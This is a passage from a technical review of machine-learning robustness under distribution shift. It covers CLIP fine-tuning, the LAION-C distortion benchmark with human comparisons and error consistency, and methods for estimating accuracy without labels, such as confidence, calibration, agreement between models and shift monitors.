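If one object has a million training images and another has 100, the geometric mean of the two counts is 10,000, the same as for two objects with 10,000 images each. Adding a million images of the common object would raise the mean only to about 14,000, but adding 900 of the rare one would raise it to about 32,000. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore recommend balancing how often objects occur. Some of the combinations they treated as new may not have been new, because they counted an object only if the caption also mentioned it, and captions often leave out background objects.

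### After further training

Developers often train CLIP further on their own images, after which a test image's similarity to the original training data predicts accuracy less well. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, fine-tuned CLIP on some styles or sources of images and tested it on one they had left out. A test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M predicted accuracy only weakly. *Alignment*, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and its correct label before fine-tuning, was a much better predictor.

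Teterwak and colleagues split five test collections at an alignment score of 0.21. They first removed images with very low scores, which were often mislabelled, and images with very high scores, which often had the label written in the picture. The best single fine-tuning method scored 84.7% on well-aligned images and 57.1% on poorly aligned ones. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly exploits features CLIP had already learned and adds few that generalise.

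Poorly aligned images are harder for any model, for instance because the object is small, and this accounts for about 15 of the 28 points in the gap. Even a model trained on the left-out images' own style or source dropped from 91.0% to 75.8%. Alignment's success as a predictor is also not very surprising, because CLIP chooses the label with the highest alignment, so alignment nearly measures whether CLIP was already right.

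Distance from the fine-tuning data still seems to matter. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. CLIP was less accurate on the datasets that differed more from ImageNet.

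## LAION-C: distortions rare in web training data

CLIP does well on sketches partly because it trained on sketches. Models trained on web images may handle noise and blur well for a similar reason, since people often upload grainy and out-of-focus photographs. Li and colleagues argue that a high score on ImageNet-C, the benchmark of fifteen common corruptions, may therefore reflect familiarity with those corruptions instead of an ability to handle unexpected ones. They built a new benchmark, LAION-C, from distortions they expected to be very rare online. It is named after the LAION collection of web images.

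The most direct test of their argument would be to retrain a model without the noisy and blurred images, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with sketches, but Li and colleagues did not do this. Training on web images also doesn't guarantee a good score. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that an open version of CLIP averaged only 54.8% on ImageNet-C at severity 4 and 42.1% at severity 5. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses a score on which higher is worse. On ImageNet-C, a SigLIP network trained on web images scored 37.5, and a transformer of the same size trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs scored 25.1. The two networks also differ in training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

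### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues chose 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, 273 for each of 16 broad classes: ball, bird, boat, bottle, butterfly, car or truck, cat, chair, dog, fish, fruit, musical instrument, primate, snake, timekeeper and tool. Having so few classes let them test people as well as models. Random guessing is right 6.25% of the time. They applied six distortions to every photograph, each at five strengths, which gave 131,040 images.

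| Distortion | What the program does | Mildest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of the image with a small picture of similar colour | Tiles 4 pixels wide | Tiles 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and separates the colours | 4 regions | 20 regions |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the image in short, slightly slanted strokes | 224 columns | 60 columns |
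| Geometric Shapes | Covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 62% of the object hidden | 93% hidden |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other photographs | 66% of the object hidden | 92% hidden |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 × 14 grid | By 50 brightness steps | By 150 to 255 steps |

Each distortion removes a cue that networks or people might use. Vertical Lines and Glitched destroy texture. Mosaic and Stickers add small pictures of other things, which can mislead a network that relies more on local detail than on overall shape. Li and colleagues set the highest strength of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing.

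### How unusual the images are

Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar images, though this doesn't show how common such images are. They don't report a matching search for their own distortions, some of which probably occur online too. Photo mosaics and glitch art are established genres, and the program for the Glitched images was inspired by a public tool for making such images.

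Li and colleagues also compared accuracy on LAION-C with accuracy on a version of ImageNet-C that has the same 16 classes. Models did well on ImageNet-C and much worse on LAION-C, and the researchers took this as a sign that LAION-C is further from the training data. This is the weakest part of their case. Accuracy alone can't distinguish images that are hard because they are unfamiliar from images that are hard because the distortion has destroyed the information. For example, a photograph taken with the lens cap on is impossible to classify, however many black images a model has trained on.

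The argument is also partly circular. Li and colleagues chose these distortions after finding that models performed well on simpler ones, then increased their strength until accuracy fell to chance. Stronger blur would also make ImageNet-C harder.

The last piece of evidence comes from comparing image features instead of accuracy. Using features from a CLIP network, Li and colleagues calculated a Fréchet score of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The score is a squared distance, so LAION-C is only about a third farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is. They give no score for the undistorted photographs. Those would also be some distance from LAION, because LAION contains far more than photographs of ImageNet's objects, so we can't tell how much of either score comes from the distortions.

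The Fréchet score compares only means and spreads, so it can also miss a small group of training images that are very similar to the test images. LAION-2B, a larger version of the collection, has two billion images. If one in 1,000 were a mosaic, the mean would hardly change, but a model would have trained on two million mosaics. Mintun and colleagues found that a small share of similar training images can be enough to make a network robust. A nearest-neighbour distance would have been a better check.

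It is still likely that these distortions are rarer online than blur, since cameras don't produce them. How much rarer they are remains unknown.

### Scores of models from 2024 and earlier

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024 that are now several generations old. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths, in percent, with results for people in the last two rows:

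| Model or observer | Average | Luminance Checkerboard | Geometric Shapes | Stickers | Mosaic | Vertical Lines | Glitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA (giant) | 67.5 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 |
| EVA-02 (large) | 66.8 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 |
| ViT-H, trained on LAION-2B | 57.3 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 |
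| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 |

ResNet-50 is less than 9 points behind the larger EVA model on clean ImageNet photographs but 48 points behind on LAION-C. If high ImageNet-C scores came only from familiarity with the distortions, the ranking of models should change a lot on LAION-C. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.66, so in about 83% of pairs the model that did better on ImageNet-C also did better on LAION-C. General accuracy probably explains some of this agreement, but ImageNet-C scores are evidently informative about accuracy on unfamiliar distortions too.

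The EVA models' lead may be partly due to familiarity. They learned by *masked image modelling*, in which the training program hides parts of each image and the network learns to fill them in. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps with hidden objects. If so, their training prepared the models for Stickers and Geometric Shapes, even if it included no such images. The evidence is mixed, because a large BEiT v2 model, also trained with masking, scored 43.8% on Stickers but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

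Li and colleagues also report that LAION-C separates models better than other benchmarks do, with a standard deviation of about 27 points compared with an average of 10 for the others. The 27-point figure probably includes differences between distortion strengths as well as between models. Among the four models in their main results that were trained on LAION-2B, the average scores have a standard deviation of only about 10 points.

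GPT-4o often classified a mosaic by its small tile pictures instead of the whole image. In one case, it labelled a mosaic of a fruit as a butterfly because many of the tiles seemed to show butterflies.

### Whether the images can still be classified

To check that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify them, Li and colleagues took the ViT-H model from the table and trained it further on 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the same six distortions. These are its accuracies, in percent:

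| Distortion | Before, average | After, average | After, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 47.7 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 90.0 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 93.4 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 92.5 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 73.7 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 14.3 |

Most of the images can still be classified. The exception is those with the strongest Stickers distortion, where even a model trained on such images was right only 14.3% of the time. The starting values of 24.6% for Stickers and 64.4% for Geometric Shapes are uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by strength implies averages of about 45% and 12%.

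The gains from training are better evidence than the distortions' difficulty that the model was unfamiliar with them. A model that could already classify mosaic images well would have gained little from training on them, but this one gained 35 points. The evidence would be stronger if Li and colleagues had repeated the training with ImageNet-C's corruptions and found smaller gains.

A model can answer correctly without recognising the object, though. Li and colleagues expect that the retrained model used cues that people wouldn't, such as bits of background. For example, blue water at the edges of the picture makes "boat" a good guess even when stickers hide the whole boat.

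### People against models

The human scores come from 19 students who each classified 600 images in a darkened cabin, for a total of 11,400 classifications. Each image stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The warm-up used other distortions, so nobody could practise on the ones in the test.

The best models scored far higher than the best people on Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes and Stickers. On the other three distortions, the best person and the best model were within 5 points. Each student apparently worked on only two distortions, with 300 images of each, so a student's score on one distortion has a standard error of almost 3 points. The "best person" in the average column combines scores from different people.

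In 2017, by contrast, people did much better than networks on distorted photographs, even when the networks had trained on the same distortion. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) asked 15 people to tell ten dog breeds apart under blur and Gaussian noise. The strongest noise was about twice as strong as the top setting in ImageNet-C. People and networks did about equally well on clean photographs. The networks had only 25 training photographs per breed, on top of their earlier ImageNet training.

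People in that experiment had unlimited time. In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), Dodge and Karam showed eight people easier pictures, such as elephants and flamingos, for a tenth of a second each. People still did far better than networks trained on clean images. Networks trained on the distortion came close to human accuracy except at the strongest levels, where people stayed ahead.

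Dodge and Karam noted that comparing people with networks trained only on clean images is unfair, because people may have seen distorted pictures before. The objection Li and colleagues raise about web-trained models therefore applies to people too. Some of the human lead in 2017 may have come from experience with blurred photographs. LAION-C is fairer in this respect, since hardly anyone has practised recognising objects behind 600 geometric shapes.

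The change from people beating models to models beating people, which Li and colleagues call a paradigm shift, had begun by 2021. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 kinds of altered image, including sketches, silhouettes and several types of noise. The best models beat people on most of them. People saw each image for only a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern that cut short further processing. Li and colleagues used LAION-C to show that the best models can also match or beat people who have 2.5 seconds to look.

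The comparison still favours the models in one way, because the test photographs come from ImageNet and most of the vision models had trained on its labels. They had therefore learned which backgrounds go with which objects in that collection. Their largest leads over people include those on the two distortions that hide most of the object, where this knowledge helps most.

### Error consistency

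Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on completely different images. *Error consistency*, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced for comparing people with networks in *Beyond accuracy*, measures how far their errors coincide. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of images on which two observers are either both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, chance alone gives

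$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose two observers are each right on 80 of 100 images. We would expect them to agree by chance on $0.64+0.04=68\%$. If they agree on 84%, then $\kappa=0.16/0.32=0.5$. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

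In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret $\kappa$ for two equally accurate observers as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement.

On LAION-C, $\kappa$ between people and models ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models use different strategies from people to reach high accuracy. This is probably right, but the $\kappa$ values are weaker evidence than they appear, because $\kappa$ can't be high when two accuracies are far apart. On Luminance Checkerboard, the average person was right 53.1% of the time and the larger EVA model 97.2%. Even if people had also failed on every image that the model got wrong, $\kappa$ would be only about 0.06. With the overall accuracies of 47.0% and 67.5%, $\kappa$ could be as high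 as about 0.60, which is above the observed values, so the gap in accuracy can't explain all of the disagreement.

The LAION-C study also has no human baseline, because every student saw different images and we can't calculate how often two people fail on the same one. Two people might also score 0.45. Geirhos and colleagues avoided this problem in 2021 by showing the same images to several people, and found that people agreed more with each other than with any model.

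Klein and colleagues, some of whom also worked on LAION-C, list it among the studies that reported error consistency without confidence intervals. In their simulations, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 images, and they recommend using at least 1,000. The full set of 11,400 answers is well above that minimum. When they reanalysed the 2021 data, the difference between people and models held up, but many differences between models did not.

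### Artificial distortions and real surprises

Li and colleagues present LAION-C as a proxy for unseen challenges, but whatever cameras often produce ends up on the web, so a test that avoids web images has to use distortions that cameras hardly ever produce. Dodge and Karam made a related point in 2017 about photographs cut into pieces and shuffled, a distortion they said doesn't arise naturally when people take or transmit pictures.

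Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann defend artificial images by comparing them with the plain bars that neuroscientists used to discover how cells in the visual system respond. That is a good argument for using LAION-C to study how a model works, but a weaker one for using the score to predict how well a model will cope with a new camera fault or an unusual storm. Taori and colleagues had found that robustness to synthetic corruptions was a poor guide to robustness on real photographs. Li and colleagues did not check whether models with high effective robustness on LAION-C also have it on unfamiliar real images.

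Some of the six distortions resemble outdoor conditions more than others. Leaves and posters hide objects much as stickers do, and sunlight through a fence makes light and dark patches, but no outdoor condition makes an object look like a mosaic of other photographs. For someone choosing a model for a street camera, the scores on Stickers and Luminance Checkerboard are probably more useful than the average over all six.

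The distortions may also become less rare in training data over time. The images and code are public, and other researchers already use them to make new test sets. *Back to Source* (2026), for example, uses them to test models that adapt while in use. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C, but a web scraper could still collect copies.

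## Estimating lost accuracy without labels

A hospital that uses a network to read new scans doesn't know at first which of the network's answers are right. It does have the scans, the network's outputs, and perhaps some labelled scans from the original source. Friedman and Chowers found that accuracy on generated images fell roughly linearly with distance from the training data, so the hospital might hope to estimate the lost accuracy by measuring that distance for its new scans.

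### A limit on the error

The best-known theorem connecting distance and error comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to classifiers with two possible labels. Write $\epsilon_S(h)$ for the error rate of classifier $h$ on the source of its training data, and $\epsilon_T(h)$ for its error rate on the new data. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

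$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of classifiers that $h$ was chosen from, such as all linear ones. The term $\tfrac12\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures the distance between the old and new inputs without using labels. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the pair disagrees on the old inputs and how often it disagrees on the new ones. If some pair disagrees on 2% of the old inputs and 30% of the new ones, the term is at least 0.28.

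The square root accounts for having only $m'$ unlabelled examples from each source, and $d$ (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ are. Among these classifiers, $h^*$ has the smallest sum of errors on the old and new data, and $\lambda$ is that sum.

The proof has three steps. On the new data, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on the new data exceeds their disagreement on the old data by at most the distance term. On the old data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these steps gives the bound, apart from the allowance for limited samples.

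The bound limits how high the error can be but doesn't predict it. The distance term comes from the worst pair in $\mathcal{H}$, while the classifier in use may be right on every input where that pair disagrees. If $\mathcal{H}$ is as flexible as the set of all deep networks of a given size, some pair probably agrees on nearly all the old inputs and disagrees on nearly all the new ones. The term is then close to 1, and the bound permits any error rate.

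The operator also can't calculate $\lambda$ without labels for the new data. If two people receive identical emails but disagree about what counts as spam, the distance is 0, and only $\lambda$ reflects the errors that a filter trained for one of them will make for the other.

Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, using linear classifiers with $d=1{,}601$ and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per type of product. With 5,000 reviews and $\delta=0.05$, the square-root term alone is about 9.7, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Getting it below 0.1 would take almost 100 million reviews per type of product. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers, and they tested only whether the theory predicts the right pattern. They roughly measured the distance between two types of product by training a classifier to tell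 their reviews apart. A classifier trained to separate positive from negative reviews made more errors on clothing reviews when its training reviews came from a type of product more distant from clothing.

### Predicting accuracy from distance

To make a forecast, an operator needs examples of how much accuracy a classifier loses at a given distance. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, produced such examples by altering labelled images. They replaced the background of every image in a set with a patch from another photograph, then applied three random edits, such as rotation or a change of brightness. They repeated this to make 3,000 altered sets of handwritten digits and 1,600 of photographs. Because the labels were still valid, Deng and Zheng could measure the classifier's accuracy on each set.

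They also measured each set's Fréchet distance from the training images, using features from the classifier itself. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91. They then fitted a straight line,

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}=w_0+w_1\,\text{FD},$$

where $\text{FD}$ is the squared Fréchet distance, and used it to predict accuracy on real datasets. They also trained a small neural network to make the prediction from the distance together with the means and spreads of the features. These are the results, in percent:

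| Test set | True accuracy | Predicted by the line | Predicted by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Pascal | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

The line failed badly on Caltech, the set where the classifier was most accurate. Caltech's photographs show one prominent object on a plain background. This makes them very different from the cluttered training photographs, so the line predicted a large loss, but it also makes them easy to classify.

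The network's predictions on the two digit sets are impressive, since the true accuracies are almost 39 points apart. The photographs are a weaker test, because all three accuracies are between 86% and 93%. Guessing 89.5% every time would have given a typical error of 3.0 points, the same as the network's. The classifier was also pretrained on ImageNet, so one of the three sets was hardly new to it.

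Deng and Zheng point out that their method relies on the altered sets resembling the images the classifier is later used on. If those images show entirely different classes, the method still returns an accuracy, but it will be wrong. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) extends this approach by trying to predict the performance of models that weren't used to train the predictor, based on differences between their training and test data.

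### The fall in confidence

A classifier gives each label a probability, and its *confidence* is the probability of the label it picks. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, compared several distances with the *difference of confidences* (DoC), which is how far average confidence falls from the held-out data to the new data. The simplest estimate assumes that accuracy falls by the same amount:

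$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{new}}=\text{acc}_{\text{old}}-(\text{conf}_{\text{old}}-\text{conf}_{\text{new}}).$$

If confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.75 and accuracy on the held-out data was 0.88, the estimated accuracy is $0.88-0.15=0.73$. A second version fits a regression on corrupted images to learn how much accuracy falls for each point of lost confidence. If it falls by 1.2 points, the estimate would be 0.70.

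Guillory and colleagues tested twelve kinds of ImageNet network. When they fitted the regressions on some corruptions and tested them on others, Fréchet distance and DoC both gave an average error of 3.9 points. Assuming no loss of accuracy gave an error of 33 points.

The results were very different on six collections of new images, including ImageNetV2, sketches and the renditions in ImageNet-R. The regressions were again fitted only on corruptions. The average error was 5.0 points for DoC with regression and 7.2 for simple subtraction. Using average confidence as the estimate gave an error of 9.2 points, and every distance measure had a larger error. Two measures based on a classifier that distinguishes old images from new ones were hardly better than assuming no loss of accuracy, which gave an error of 23 points.

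A relation between distance and accuracy learned from blur and noise did not hold for sketches. Guillory and colleagues leave open whether the failure comes from the distances or from the corruptions used to fit the regressions. The Caltech result suggests that the distances are at least part of the problem.

An estimate that is off by 5 points on average can reveal a serious failure, but it isn't very precise. If an operator instead labels 100 randomly chosen new images and measures accuracy on them, the average error is about 4 points even in the hardest case, where accuracy is near 50%, and this holds for every kind of shift. The advantage of DoC is that the operator can repeat it each day without labeling new images.

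DoC also did worse than average confidence on defocus blur and Gaussian blur, and it brought no improvement for a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. It failed most clearly on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be hard, where its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 38.9 points, or 29.3 when the regression was fitted to natural shifts instead of corruptions.

### When confidence stays high

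Subtracting the fall in confidence gives the right accuracy only if the network is equally overconfident on the old and new data. In the example, confidence exceeded accuracy by 2 points on the held-out data. Suppose confidence on the new data is 0.75 but true accuracy is 0.55. The gap is then 20 points, and the estimate of 0.73 is 18 points too high.

This gap usually does grow. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured it on 80 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. A network is *calibrated* if it is right on 80% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 80%, and likewise at every other level. To measure departures from this, they sorted the $N$ images into groups $B_s$ of similar confidence and averaged the gaps:

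$$\text{ECE}=\sum_s\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_s)-\text{conf}(B_s)\big|.$$

This is the *expected calibration error*. Average confidence differs from accuracy by at most this amount, and by exactly this amount if the network is overconfident in every group.

The usual remedy is *temperature scaling*, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Developers choose the constant using held-out data, and a constant above 1 makes every answer less confident. The table gives calibration error in percentage points. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the corrupted versions reached or exceeded.

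| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Average of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean and mildly corrupted images, but much less well on strongly corrupted ones. On a dataset of ad clicks, calibration under shift was worse with temperature scaling than without it. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks was the most reliable method, and Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit.

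Networks trained on handwritten digits were also mostly confident about images from another collection that contained no digits. Kang and colleagues found that a network's output drifts towards a constant far from its training data, which should make a classifier less confident there, but the calibration results mean that confidence often falls more slowly than accuracy.

A single temperature also causes problems when some classes are rare. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier is 95% confident when it answers "harmless" and right 90% of the time, but 60% confident when it answers "cancer" and right 80% of the time. Lowering all its confidences corrects its overconfidence in "harmless" but worsens its underconfidence in "cancer". The two errors may cancel out on the held-out data but not at a clinic where cancer is more common.

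*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents MOVAL, a tool that fits a separate correction for each class and also combines several confidence scores. The paper reports that, across 6,572 test settings, MOVAL reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification and by more than half on tasks where a network outlines objects in an image. MOVAL can also estimate measures other than accuracy, such as the share of cancers that a classifier detects. This matters because if 5% of patients have cancer, a classifier that labels every case harmless is 95% accurate but detects no cancers.

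### Agreement between models

Another kind of estimate compares the answers of several networks. The line that Miller and colleagues found between ordinary and shifted accuracy, on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale, would predict the loss, but an operator can't draw it without labels for the shifted data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer follows almost the same line, with nearly equal slope $a$ and intercept $b$:

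$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{\text{new}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{\text{old}})+b.$$

The operator therefore measures agreement between many pairs of networks on the old and new data, fits $a$ and $b$, and applies them to a network's known accuracy on the old data. For ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a ResNet-50 with 76.1% accuracy on the original test, this line predicts 66.1% on the new one. The line fitted to true accuracies predicts 64.1%, so in this case using agreement raises the estimate by about 2 points.

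The table compares average errors in percentage points. *Thresholded confidence* is an alternative method. If held-out accuracy is 88%, it finds the confidence level that 88% of the held-out images exceed, then counts how many new images exceed it. The last column gives the errors for DoC without a regression.

| Shifted test | Agreement | Thresholded confidence | DoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt test set | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
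| ImageNetV2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Wildlife cameras in other places | 5.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.6 |

Agreement gives good estimates only when accuracy follows a line, which it doesn't for the wildlife cameras or the tumour images. Unlike with the other methods, the operator can detect this problem without labels, because agreement doesn't follow a line there either. The $R^2$ for agreement was 0.42 for the cameras and 0.23 for the tumour images, compared with 0.995 for the satellite images.

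The method also needs at least three networks, although copies saved during a single training run can be enough. With such copies, the estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. For other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, agreement may still follow a line, but its slope and intercept don't match those of the accuracy line. Nobody has fully explained why they match for neural networks.

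The method would fail for networks that make the same errors, because they would agree even when they were wrong. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found a milder form of this problem in models adapted from the same pre-trained model. Agreement on the new data was too high when the models differed only in the order of their training examples or in which examples they received. Starting each model's last layer from different random values largely solved this. For CLIP on CIFAR-10-C, the estimates were then off by 14.6% of the true accuracy on average, compared with 37.0% for models that differed only in the order of the data.

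Using an outside model is another way to avoid shared errors. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the classifier's answers with CLIP's and estimates accuracy from how well the classifier agrees with the combination. The average error was 6.53 points, barely better than the 6.72 of the best earlier method tested. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP raised the error to 7.32, a bigger difference than the new method's lead over the earlier one.

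### Language models

Agreement-on-the-line also works for some language models. GPT-2 and OPT models were adapted to answer questions about Wikipedia articles, then tested on questions about Reddit posts. The estimates were off by 3.5% of the true score, provided the models' last layers had started from different random values. Models pre-trained on different text collections also fell on a common line. But these models are small and old, and each task required training a new last layer, whereas people now mostly use language models by writing prompts.

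*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement in place of correct answers to calibrate the confidence of models that reason before answering. When the method was calibrated on maths problems in some languages and tested on problems in others, its calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the probabilities that the models assigned to their own words. The method's mathematical guarantee does not apply under such a shift, so the evidence is purely experimental. A variant that also used the word probabilities did worse than the uncorrected word probabilities when the type of maths problem changed.

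The spread of a model's internal representations may also help to estimate its accuracy. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) reports a wider spread on sets of questions where the model gets more answers right. In one test, the spread for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 0.076 at 30% correct to 0.089 at 100%. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the rise from 0.190 to 0.194 was less than twice its standard error. The typical spread also differs greatly between models, so an operator would need labelled examples to convert it into an accuracy estimate.

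Many developers instead ask a second language model to judge the answers. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge accepts a share $s=0.9\,\theta+0.2\,(1-\theta)$, so

$$\theta=\frac{s-0.2}{0.9-0.2}.$$

With 55% of answers accepted, accuracy is 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this type of correction stays unbiased when accuracy differs between the labelled and new data, as long as the judge accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Most other corrections become biased. One of them uses labelled data to measure the share of correct answers among those accepted and among those rejected, then applies these shares to the new data. If accuracy on the labelled data was 75%, the shares are 93% and 27%, and the estimate for the new data is 63% instead of 50%.

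All these methods can miss changes that the model doesn't detect. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that part of a shift involves variables that a language model can't infer from the text, and that ignoring them biases estimates made without labels. It offers a bound that accounts for them. An operator needs labels from the new data to measure how strong these variables are, as with Ben-David and colleagues' $\lambda$.

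### Harmful and harmless shifts

A large shift can cost nothing, and a small one can cost a great deal. If the correct label for each input stays the same, a model's accuracy depends only on how often it meets inputs that it gets wrong. Call the set of those inputs $M$. Then

$$\text{acc}_{\text{old}}-\text{acc}_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{new}}(M)-p_{\text{old}}(M),$$

where $p(M)$ is the share of inputs that fall in $M$. Imagine a bank whose model is right about every loan applicant except the self-employed, who make up 5% of applicants. If the bank opens branches in another region and its other applicants become much older and richer, the data shift a long way but accuracy stays at 95%. If the self-employed rise to 15% and nothing else changes, most measures of distance barely move, but accuracy falls to 85%.

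Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested how well monitors distinguish these cases. They studied TabPFN and TabICL, two *tabular foundation models*. These models take a table of labelled rows, such as past loan applicants, and predict labels for new rows without training on that table. Across 14 shifts, the effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 9.4 points to a loss of 83.5. Nguyen and colleagues counted a loss of more than 4.8 points as harmful.

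Their own monitor, CALD, briefly retrains the model's last layers to change its answers on a batch of new rows while still giving the right labels on some familiar labelled rows. These goals conflict when the new rows resemble the familiar ones, so the loss on the familiar rows stays high. If the new rows are very different, the conflict mostly disappears and the loss falls. CALD raises an alarm when the loss is lower than in about 95% of trial runs on ordinary data.

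The table shows how often three kinds of monitor raised an alarm, in percent. An ideal monitor would score near 0 in the first three rows and 100 in the others. For the image datasets, another network first turned each picture into a list of numbers.

| Shift | Change in accuracy, points | Nearest-neighbour distance | MMD | CALD on TabPFN | CALD on TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
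| Diabetes Readmission | +2.3 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 100 |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour images) | −8.9 | 95 | 100 | 19 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | −12.4 | 10 | 68 | 100 | 99 |
| UCI Heart Disease | −15.6 | 99 | 100 | 71 | 71 |
| Covertype | −83.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Nearest-neighbour distance raised an alarm every time on the income data, where accuracy had risen by 9.4 points, but only 10% of the time on CIFAR-10.1, where accuracy had fallen by 12.4 points. The distance measures detected most of the harmful shifts largely because they raised alarms in almost every case.

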